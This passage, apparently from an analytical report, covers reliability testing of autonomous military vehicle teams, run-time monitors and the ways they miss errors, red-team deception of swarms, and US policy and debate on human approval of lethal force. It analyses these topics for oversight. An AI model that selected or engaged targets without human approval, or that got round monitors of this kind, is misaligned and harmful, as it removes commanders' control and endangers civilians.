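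Ukraine's Lava regiment reported in autumn 2026 that the supply robot with a set speed for each section had driven 93 percent of a 20-kilometre combat supply route without operator control. Another robot had first travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then used its cameras to identify the road and any obstacles. UA.News reported that it covered nearly 20 kilometres without intervention, but Censor.NET reported more precisely that an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres.

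The regiment's robot commander said such vehicles depend less on a continuous link, and he hopes that one person will eventually manage several. The run is weak evidence that they depend less on the link, because the operator had a working one when the robot needed help. If the link had failed at the start of the 1.4 kilometres where the robot needed a driver, it would have had to stop, turn back or carry on alone.

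## How reliable a team is and how that can be tested

The Lava regiment's robot needed an operator for 1.4 kilometres of a 20-kilometre run, but one run isn't enough to predict how often such a robot will need help over the next hundred runs. Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated time under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a truck that finishes 98 of 100 runs on gravel might finish only 50 in mud.

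A team's reliability depends on whether each vehicle works, whether the group still finishes the job when some vehicles fail, and whether every vehicle stays within its orders. The sergeant's twelve vehicles could all run perfectly and deliver the ammunition, yet break their orders by driving through the village.

### Twelve vehicles at 98 percent

If each of the twelve vehicles finishes the night without help 98 percent of the time, and failures are unrelated, the chance that all twelve do so is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78 percent. At least one vehicle will therefore need help on more than one night in five.

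The job may not need all twelve vehicles. If any ten are enough, this redundancy raises the chance of success to 99.8 percent. But a spare aircraft can't replace a ground vehicle that carries ammunition. If the crossing needs all four ground vehicles, at least one of the two boats and any four of the six aircraft, the chance of success is about 92 percent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the ground vehicles, which have no spare. Adding a fifth, with a duplicate load, would raise the figure to 99.6 percent, while doubling the number of aircraft would barely change it.

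Extra vehicles make it harder to keep the whole team within its orders. If each vehicle has a 1 percent chance of straying into the forbidden area around the village, the chance that at least one does so is 11 percent with 12 vehicles and 21 percent with 24. Automatic replacement can add to the problem. If an aircraft drops out because its task took it somewhere dangerous or forbidden, the software may send another to the same place.

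### When every vehicle fails together

Multiplying the vehicles' individual success rates is only correct if one vehicle's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This is rarely true when twelve vehicles share software, a map and the weather. Suppose each vehicle still finishes 98 percent of the time, but about half its failures come from a fault that stops the whole team at once, such as a bad map.

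| | Unrelated failures | Half the failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| A given vehicle finishes | 98% | 98% |
| All twelve finish | 78% | 88% |
| Fewer than ten finish | 1 night in 650 | 1 night in 100 |
| None finishes | Practically never | 1 night in 100 |

Shared faults make a night with no failures more likely, because the failures fall on fewer nights. They also remove most of the benefit of spare vehicles. The bad map stops every vehicle one night in a hundred, however many the sergeant adds.

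The OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell had failures of this kind. One older model of aircraft began to crash in high wind. Adams and colleagues thought the most likely cause was gusts tilting the aircraft past a limit in their settings, after which they stopped correcting themselves. Every aircraft with the same settings would have had the same weakness. The mobile network was another shared weakness, because each time the team restarted it, they had to restart every vehicle.

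One remedy is to use several different methods for the same task, because a complete failure becomes rarer as their number grows. Agha and colleagues therefore gave each robot several ways to estimate its movement. An army could do the same across a team by mixing vehicle models, though each model would then need its own tests and spare parts. A cheaper precaution is to install a software update on half the vehicles first.

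### Losses and traffic jams at Fort Campbell

On 16 November 2021, the OFFSET team laid out 91 real vehicles and planned to launch them all at once. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them went out, many of them more than once. The simulated enemy disabled many. Within 15 minutes, most of the aircraft that had launched were back because they had been hit, had finished their tasks or were low on battery.

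Two days later, an operator ordered five aircraft to attack a fortified target that several vehicles had to engage simultaneously. Only one took off. If each aircraft had launched independently with the 81 percent success rate of 16 November, the chance that no more than one of the five would take off was about 1 in 200. A shared cause is plausible because the network was failing that afternoon, although any long exercise is likely to include some unlikely events.

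Working aircraft also blocked one another. For 16 November, Brown and Adams counted 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few that lasted longer. Most blockages therefore used some battery power but did not end a flight.

The team had planned for 240 vehicles, but the expected launch zone had room for only 206, even with aircraft just 2 metres apart. That spacing was less than the possible error in their positions, which was 5 metres. In simulated launches of 60 aircraft, increasing the spacing up to about 4 metres reduced the total time aircraft spent blocked. Launching in three waves also worked better at Fort Campbell than launching in one or six.

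In these simulations, tighter spacing produced fewer blockages because aircraft that never left the launch zone could not block others elsewhere. The blockages lasted much longer, however, so an evaluator who only counted them would have chosen the worst layout.

### What 82.3 percent measured

Oberacker and colleagues write in their abstract that the team in the MOSAIC exploration test completed 82.3 percent of its tasks although one of its five robots failed completely during the mission. Their results explain that water damage had disabled that robot earlier in the test campaign, before the final 40-minute run. The team therefore started the run with four robots and a known gap, which is easier than losing one halfway through, so the test does not prove that a team can cope with a loss during a run.

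The 82.3 percent is the share of attempted measurements that succeeded, 14 out of 17. Even if the attempts were independent, a sample this small is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 57 to 96 percent. The team identified only 18 of the 32 rocks and sand patches at the site and took full scientific measurements of seven. Some of the successful measurements were of little use because the soil was too wet for one instrument to give meaningful readings.

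The team kept working without its fifth robot, partly because the operator took over its job. The missing robot was the only one that could recognise rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand. A fault on another robot added to the work. The operator was busy 78 percent of the time, above the 70 percent at which earlier studies found that people performed worse.

### Accidents at sea in 2025

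During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. Reuters also described an earlier test in which an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error.

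The collision shows that a team can be unsafe even when each vehicle has a safe response to its own faults. Stopping is often reasonable for a boat with a software fault, but only if the boats around it can detect the stopped boat and steer clear.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats had failed in a Navy exercise that May. So many failures at once suggest a shared cause. Anduril, whose technology the newspaper was examining, said such problems were a normal part of developing weapons.

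An accident rate can't be calculated from these reports, because they don't include how many hours or missions the boats completed safely. Two accidents would be alarming in 20 missions but might be better than human crews manage in 20,000. Newspapers are also less likely to report accidents that cause no damage and aren't filmed.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a team completes 300 missions without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of that record would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The record is therefore just about compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent, by the usual standard that statisticians call 95 percent confidence. The general rule is that after n independent missions without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3.)

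| Missions without a failure | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The airborne brigade whose four ground vehicles made more than fifty runs did not publish how many runs failed. Even if none did, each vehicle could still have a failure rate of 6 percent per run. If the sergeant had twelve vehicles with that failure rate, and their failures were unrelated, all twelve would finish on fewer than half her nights. A single failure in 300 missions raises the highest failure rate consistent with the record from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

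The rule requires independent trials, and trials of a team are seldom independent. Twelve vehicles that complete 25 missions together make 300 vehicle runs. But if the main danger is a fault that stops the whole team, there have been only 25 chances to observe it, and it could occur in as many as 12 percent of missions.

The trials also have to resemble the missions that follow. If 270 of the 300 failure-free runs were on dry ground and 30 in mud, the failure rate in mud could still be 10 percent. An army that expects to fight in mud should plan for that rate.

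Combat differs from any random sample of conditions because the enemy chooses some of them. A pattern of light that confuses a camera once in a million natural scenes is a negligible risk until the enemy discovers it and reproduces it every time, and ordinary supply runs would not measure that risk, however many were made.

Finally, test results apply only to the software the vehicles were running at the time. A change to the map display probably leaves most of them valid, but a retrained neural network can behave differently on ground that the old one handled well. DARPA says retraining for new terrain can take a day. Repeating 300 missions at two a day would take five months, so an army that updates its vehicles every month could not finish before the next update. It has to decide which tests to repeat and rely on quicker methods for the rest.

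### Simulation and staged field tests

Simulation is the cheapest way to test a team's reliability. Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulated launches at two sites before the exercise, far more than anyone could have flown. Afterwards they simulated the mission of 16 November 20 times. The simulations produced an average of 38 blockages at the start, compared with 31 in the field, and closely matched how long the real blockages lasted.

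The computer simulation was wrong about one building, where it showed many blockages and the real mission had none. In the field, the mock enemy's tags protected that building and disabled aircraft that came near, so no crowd formed, but the computer simulation had no enemy. Brown and Adams accept this for comparing launch layouts, but consider a simulated enemy necessary for understanding how a whole mission would turn out. A thousand simulated missions without a failure don't lower the failure rate in the table above, because they can only reveal faults that someone has built into the simulation.

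Field tests reveal some of the other faults, and it makes sense to enlarge them in stages. The second OFFSET team, Taranta and colleagues, tested its system about every six months over four years, first indoors and then in urban training areas. The third outdoor test showed that the original network design did not scale to larger swarms, and the team used what it learned to field larger swarms in later tests. An army that tests four vehicles and then buys a hundred skips the tests that would reveal such a fault.

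### Monitors that enforce simple limits

A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a vehicle while it operates and intervenes when the vehicle is about to exceed a limit. One example is the rules program in GURU, which blocks forbidden actions. A monitor might check only position, speed and battery level, and respond only by slowing the vehicle, stopping it or sending it home.

The monitor is useful because it is simple. Engineers can test a program with a few rules far more thoroughly than a neural network that interprets camera pictures. If they retrain the network, the monitor stays the same, so most of the evidence about the monitor remains valid.

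The monitor must brake the vehicle 27 metres before the edge of the forbidden area, to allow 7 metres for stopping distance and 20 metres for position error.

Suppose again that each of twelve vehicles has a 1 percent chance of entering that area, which gives an 11 percent chance that at least one does. A monitor that stops 95 percent of intrusions cuts this to 0.6 percent. But if a fifth of the intrusions happen because the vehicle's position estimate is wrong, and the monitor uses the same estimate, it will miss all of those and the chance will be 2.8 percent, almost five times as high. A monitor therefore needs its own source of position, or at least a way to tell when the shared one is unreliable.

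Monitors also stop vehicles that are doing nothing wrong. If a monitor wrongly stops each vehicle on 1 percent of missions, a team of twelve will have at least one needless stop on about 11 percent of missions. A boat that is stopped this way will drift. Monitors also can't enforce a limit that they can't measure. A monitor can keep aircraft 300 metres from a village, but it has no simple way to prevent them from revealing the crossing point.

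### Playing the enemy

In a red-team exercise, people play the enemy and try to make the system fail. They may try to deceive the vehicles with false information or hijack them. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* describes a 2025 Defense Innovation Unit trial in Alaska that exposed problems with American drones, including their response to jamming.

Teams need such exercises more than single vehicles do, because members that share a map and divide tasks can also spread false information to one another. If one aircraft is deceived and reports a bog as a dry track, four ground vehicles may drive into it. The exercise should test whether the software detects that one vehicle's reports conflict with the others', and whether the operator can exclude that vehicle without halting the team. It should also test whether the monitors still enforce their limits when the planning software has been fooled.

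A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, it hasn't measured a failure rate. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because the red team chooses its attacks instead of drawing them at random. A real enemy may also have more time or better ideas.

### Gaps in the recorded data

Engineers can use recorded data to work out why a mission failed and to replay what the sensors detected through a new version of the software. Replay is a quick way to check whether an update still recognises a ditch recorded on an earlier mission. It can't fully test the driving, because if the vehicle had steered differently, its sensors would have detected different things from that point on.

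At Fort Campbell, the vehicles sent their data over the mobile network, so when the network failed, the engineers had no record of the vehicles' movements at the time they most needed one. On 18 November, the log omitted tasks from the mission plan, and its count of vehicles with tasks rose with each new order and never fell. In the MOSAIC test, one robot's software recorded it as planning for 81 percent of the mission, although it was taking measurements for much of that time.

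Each vehicle should therefore keep an onboard record, including the orders it received, its software version and every time a person or a monitor intervened. That record survives if the link breaks but is lost if the vehicle burns, so the vehicle also needs to send the most important facts to a teammate or the operator while it still has a connection.

### Field early or test first?

One argument for giving soldiers unfinished vehicles is that engineers can't foresee every kind of mud, and an enemy may change its jamming before a long test programme ends. Delay also keeps soldiers driving the supply trucks. And if Rowland and Hester are right that robots change how a brigade fights only when it has enough of them, the Army won't learn how to use them by testing a handful. ArcticToday reports that in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave troops more authority to test and buy small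 drones themselves.

The case for testing first is that soldiers and manufacturers both have reasons to overlook problems. The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check whether equipment works in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people.

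The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, agrees with part of each case. It recommends that the Pentagon accept more risk and discard failures quickly, but modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them. It warns that severely cutting testing capacity could discourage soldiers from adopting the new systems. The low trust among crews at Fort Carson makes that warning credible.

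Much of the disagreement depends on how common and how serious the failures are. If a vehicle fails on one mission in ten, a unit that runs 30 missions has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one mission in a thousand, the chance is 3 percent. Early fielding is therefore a good way to find frequent faults, and a reasonable one when the usual result is a truck stuck in mud, but it is a poor way to find a rare fault that sends an armed vehicle or a heavy truck into a village. Rare faults that serious require monitors, red teams and deliberate tests before the vehicle reaches a unit.

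Army testers have tried a middle course with a crewed air-defence vehicle, the SGT STOUT. The U.S. Army's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* reports that testing began in 2020 and four units received early versions in 2022. Testers then joined the units' planned exercises to watch soldiers operate and maintain the vehicles. For autonomous teams, this approach would also provide more of the missions needed for statistical analysis. Ten brigades that each run 30 missions could pool records from 300, provided they all use the same version of the software and report their failures.

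## Human judgment over the use of force

Testing can show how often an armed vehicle stays within its orders, but it can't settle who may order the vehicle to fire.

### Authority to move and authority to attack

The captain can set separate permissions for each function of the sergeant's armed ground vehicle. It may drive anywhere on the near bank until five o'clock and point its camera at anything within 400 metres of the landing, but its gun stays locked until she approves a target. A separate program controls the lock, so a fault in the route planner can't unlock the gun.

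Separating these permissions makes sense because a wrong turn usually just wastes time and the sergeant can often correct it, but nobody can take back a burst of gunfire. An attack also requires judgments that driving doesn't. Under the law of war, whoever decides on it has to ask whether the target is military, whether the people there are trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

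The route can still affect the decision to shoot. Suppose the planner avoids an exposed road and sends the armed vehicle past a farm, where its camera picks up three men carrying something long. The captain must decide within seconds, in the dark, whether to fire at men the vehicle would not have met on the road. A limit on where an armed vehicle may drive is therefore partly a limit on the use of force.

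### Where US policy draws the line

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage (attack) targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

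Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on who flies it or times the strike. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks. If a person chose the target beforehand, the drone does not count as autonomous, even though it times its own attack.

A weapon can be autonomous even with a person on the loop. The directive's class of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons would include a gun that selects targets and fires unless a sergeant cancels the shot.

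The directive doesn't apply to mines or to unarmed vehicles, which make up eleven of her twelve. Leaving out mines is a little odd, since Dean Korsak, an officer quoted by Task & Purpose, illustrates the basic problem with autonomous weapons by pointing to the landmine, which can't tell friend from foe and is hard to recall.

### A route, a ranking and a group approval

A vehicle that chooses its route but not its target is the easy case, since driving itself doesn't make it an autonomous weapon system.

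Software that ranks targets is harder to classify. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that store and update thousands of possible targets before a conflict, and the US Maven Smart System, which manages and partly automates targeting work. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that such software only sorts and recommends, while analysts check the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. By that account, a person still selects the target.

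But the ranking can include a judgment the commander would want to make herself. Suppose software scores each of two vehicles near the river by multiplying the threat it would pose if it were military by the probability that it is.

| | Threat if military (0–10) | Probability it is military | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
| Vehicle B | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |

A comes first, although there is a 40 percent chance that it is a civilian vehicle. If the software had to drop anything below 90 percent before ranking, only B would appear. Whoever wrote the formula decided how much doubt a high threat score can outweigh. The captain can overrule the ranking only if the screen shows both columns, rather than just "A, 5.4". If the software has 200 possible targets and shows her ten, she can reject a bad one but can't tell whether the launcher she is looking for is among the other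 190.

A single approval for twenty drones can involve very different amounts of human judgment. If a captain approves twenty pictures of twenty tanks, one for each drone, she has made twenty decisions with one signature. At 15 seconds a picture, that takes five minutes. If she has only one minute, she has three seconds for each picture, which is little better than approving them without looking.

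She might instead approve an attack on a group. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a brigade that launches a swarm against a "particular formation of enemy tanks", a phrase from Pentagon policy, which gives it as an example of a specific target group. Scouts found the tanks 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

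The delay matters because the tanks can keep moving. At 20 kilometres per hour, they could be anywhere in an area of about 9 square kilometres after five minutes. After 20 minutes they could be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres, an area of about 140 square kilometres. A drone that finds a tank in the smaller area has probably found one of the right ones. In the larger area, "the formation" comes close to meaning any tank the drone finds, and the person who gave the approval knew nothing about the place where the drone finds it.

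Approving targets as a group also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If the software identifies each target correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that it identifies every target in a group of twenty correctly is only 36 percent.

### A new target after the first is destroyed

Suppose the seventh of the twenty drones arrives after its target tank is already burning. It could crash in an empty field, attack the next tank on a list the captain approved, or search for another one. The captain selected the tanks on the list, so a drone that attacks one of them is still semi-autonomous. If it searches for a tank she did not select, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, although it may use the same camera and recognition software.

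A list of approved targets can go out of date. A captain may approve a strike on a tank after judging that it would endanger nobody else, but an ambulance may then stop beside the tank. Approval depends on the place and time as well as the target, so it should expire, and the drone should check for any changes it can recognise.

The directive partly covers this case. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". A jammed drone can't obtain input, so it must terminate the engagement.

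Switching off the twenty drones' search function doesn't remove the need for a review, even if nobody plans to use it often. A weapon avoids the directive's special approval as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* fairly criticises the US definitions as imprecise, because many existing weapons fit several categories depending on their mode. The rule on modes is still clear for these drones, because an operator can turn the search function on.

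### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. A commander might exercise this judgment beforehand by deciding what kind of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

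Officials often describe the policy as stricter than its text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe US military practice, but the directive doesn't require it. Lawfare explains that the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review. Yet many people inside the department believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, according to a War on the Rocks article by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive.

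The standard deliberately leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. Tan cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down rockets over an empty sea needs less supervision than one beside a village. But nobody can show that a weapon has failed the standard without first agreeing on the level of judgment its surroundings require.

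The other requirements are more concrete. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to its commander's limits on time and area, and be robust enough that failures are unlikely and their consequences small. Its controls must show a trained operator which actions she has to take, which the weapon will take, and how to switch its functions on and off.

Autonomous weapons also need senior review twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer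 covers it. When engineers can retrain the software in a day, much depends on who decides that a change is too small to require new reviews.

Some weapons don't need the senior review, though the rest of the directive still applies to them.

| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes on a tank the operator chose |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack | A gun that shoots down incoming rockets |
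| Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles | A turret that protects the supply column from drones |
| Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects | A jammer that cuts an enemy drone's link |

Except for the one covering semi-autonomous weapons, these exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. An autonomous turret in the sergeant's column that shot down drones under her supervision could go without senior review, but one that selected approaching soldiers as targets would need it.

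Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A spokesperson told the publication in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no weapon had met the conditions for review, or those that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review is strict or has ever stopped a weapon.

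### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

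The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is a weaker requirement than approval before an attack. The sergeant could meet it by stopping a gun in mid-burst, and perhaps by reading the log the next morning and changing a setting. Correction after the event is often good enough for a supply truck, but for a gun the definition would need to specify that she can act before the shot.

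A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to US policy. The Pentagon's other plans for autonomy have moved faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo under which a new command for drones and robots is meant to be working by 1 October 2027.

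### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. It did so with its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to attack, when it approved a new version in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed that version and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so the passages Bloomberg quoted are the only public evidence of the new wording.

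A chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the most discussed sentence, the speed of future warfare and opponents' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The word "may" makes the sentence a forecast, not permission to field anything. The document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply them.

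Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. The official also didn't say which decisions count as critical, so the statement may allow some decisions to be made without a human in the loop.

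### Is orchestration software a weapon?

In a hypothetical team of twenty drones, each drone can only fly to a coordinate it is given and explode. A program on a server picks the twenty coordinates from camera reports and sends them out without anyone's approval. An inspector who examined only the drones would find no autonomous weapon, even though no person chose the targets.

To cover this case, CSIS proposes that the revised directive's definition include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or is the software that commands one. CSIS argues that the decision to strike increasingly happens in the orchestration software, while people still judge autonomy by looking at the drone.

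The proposed definition is sound, but CSIS also says the proposal would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader than the definition. The sergeant's route planner can lead to a kill by sending an armed vehicle past a farm, and so can a program that decides which unit gets ammunition first. If all such programs needed senior review, the three officials would have little time for the software that picks targets.

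Tan replies that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. He wants the Pentagon to state how precisely an operator must describe a specific target group, and to explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit into the existing categories. He agrees with CSIS that autonomy may come to lie in a network of machines instead of a single weapon.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Extending the definition to software would cover the server that sends the coordinates, but it would not settle whether a brigade's drones may chase scattered tanks. A tighter rule on target groups would settle that question but might leave it unclear whether the server is covered.

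Congress may settle part of the question. A House committee bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover even software that ranks targets for a person to approve, which is outside both the present definition and the one CSIS proposes.

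### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control" instead of appropriate judgment. No treaty defines the phrase, but in most versions it means that a person responsible for an attack knows enough about the target, the surroundings and the weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can limit the weapon or stop it in time. A captain who approves twenty pictures in a minute hardly has meaningful control, despite having a part in every decision. Approving each shot might not be necessary if the captain sends a weapon against radars in a small, empty area for ten minutes.

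An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the term "meaningful" control too vague and contentious, and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate and conscious judgment. The new term draws attention to whether a person consciously deliberates or just rubber-stamps a decision, but mindful control would be at least as hard to verify as meaningful control.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They disagree on whether new law is needed and how much it should forbid.

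| | New binding rules? | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross (2021) | Yes | Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people; restrict the rest by target, area and time, with a person able to intervene |
| States seeking a treaty, such as Austria | Yes | Ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control and regulate the others |
| United States (2023) | Prefers voluntary commitments | Appropriate human judgment, under existing law |
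| Russia (2023) | No | Existing law is enough |
| China (2022) | Yes, for a narrow class | Ban lethal weapons that work without any human control, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve by learning |

These positions predate the UN sessions of 2026, which may have changed some of them. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but in July of that year Tan wrote that the talks had not reached their central goals, partly because states still disagreed about definitions.

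Two hypothetical drones show how far apart the positions are. The first spends ten minutes searching two square kilometres of empty steppe for tanks, and turns back if its operator calls. US policy would allow it after senior review, the Red Cross might accept it with those limits, and neither China's ban nor Russia's reading of existing law would forbid it. The second drone is the same but hunts soldiers on foot. The Red Cross would prohibit it outright, while the US, Russian and Chinese positions hardly change. China's ban would cover neither drone because an operator can call them back. Makers could avoid that ban by fitting an off switch, so it would affect very few weapons.

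### The speed argument

The joint targeting doctrine contains a short version of the most common argument for autonomous attack. The full argument is that combat is becoming too fast for a person to approve each attack and that opponents will stop requiring approval, so an army that wants to win must stop requiring it too.

The claim about speed is true in some fights. If ten attack drones come at the sergeant's column at 50 metres per second and her sensors detect them a kilometre away, she has 20 seconds to respond. If each approval takes 4 seconds, she can approve shots at only five of them before the rest arrive.

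The objection is that this example is about defence, which US policy already provides for. A supervised turret that shoots only at incoming drones needs neither senior review nor her approval for each shot. She usually has more time when her own side starts the attack. If a drone takes five minutes to reach the river, a 15-second approval adds 5 percent to that time.

Defenders of the claim can point to a rocket launcher that is visible for ten seconds between two barns. Jamming gives them a better argument than speed does, because a drone without a link can't receive an approval however much time the captain has. The former official in War on the Rocks cites this as one reason the war in Ukraine showed a need for AI-enabled weapons. A person can still give approval before launch, but if jamming then cuts the link, that approval and the limits that go with it are the last things a person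 can decide.

The public evidence that opponents will drop human approval is weaker. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically at movement. This is one person's account of other countries' intentions. Such a weapon would also fire at animals, decoys and its own side, so an opponent who built one might regret it. The prediction would also be self-fulfilling if every army dropped approval because it expected the others to.

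The defence of using weapons that need no human approval is that no army can verify whether its opponents' weapons require it. Whether a drone waits for approval may depend on one line of software, which an inspector can't see from outside and an engineer can change overnight. This is a strong argument against relying on an opponent's restraint and a reason to prepare to face such weapons, but it doesn't settle whether an army should use them itself.

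The conclusion also assumes that an army would fight better if its machines could fire without human approval. In a hypothetical case with 100 possible targets, 10 percent of the machine's choices are wrong. Waiting for a person to approve each choice lets 15 targets escape but cuts the share of wrong choices among the remaining 85 to 2 percent.

| | Attacks | Right target | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
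| No approval | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Approval | 85 | about 83 | about 2 |

Requiring human approval prevents about eight bad strikes but also about seven good ones. An army would probably do without approval if the wrong targets were burnt-out trucks, but would keep it if they were ambulances or its own soldiers. The decision also depends on the machine's error rate. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons because it says the technology isn't reliable enough yet. The figures in the table would change if the error rate fell to 1 percent, but an army would first have to measure that rate against an enemy who uses decoys.

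Defenders of the conclusion can answer that nobody is proposing to remove people altogether. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend". This is an argument for having people approve the kind of target, the area and the time instead of each shot. It makes the conclusion more plausible, but also much weaker than "approval must go", because somebody still approves those limits.

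So the argument justifies supervised defence against incoming weapons, and perhaps attacks on distinctive military equipment within tight limits when the communications link is likely to fail. It doesn't justify letting weapons search freely for people to attack, because people are harder to identify than tanks and can surrender.

### Are fully autonomous weapons already in use?

CSIS says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. But later in the same paper, it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and gives this as a reason for the United States to hurry.

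Both statements could be true if one refers to end-to-end autonomy, which covers the whole mission, and the other to the US definition, which covers only selecting and engaging a target. If a soldier launches a drone along a planned route and it picks and attacks a truck by itself in the last minute, the drone meets the US definition but isn't autonomous from end to end. But CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same passage where it denies that anyone has fielded complete autonomy, so the paper doesn't support a firm conclusion either way.

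By the US definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that switches on, and the operator doesn't choose which one. It causes less alarm than newer drones because a radar signal is distinctive and people don't emit one. Claims about weapons that recognise vehicles or people by camera are more disputed. In 2021, UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link, but they didn't establish that a drone had chosen a particular victim.

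Video of a strike can't establish whether the pilot or the drone selected the target. Suppose a drone loses its link 800 metres from a truck and hits it anyway. The pilot may have marked the truck before the link failed, leaving terminal guidance to finish the attack, or the drone may have found the truck by itself. The video would look the same in either case. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera and a powerful processor, but not which mode it was in. The best evidence would be the drone's own log together with a record of the pilot's commands, and armies seldom publish either.

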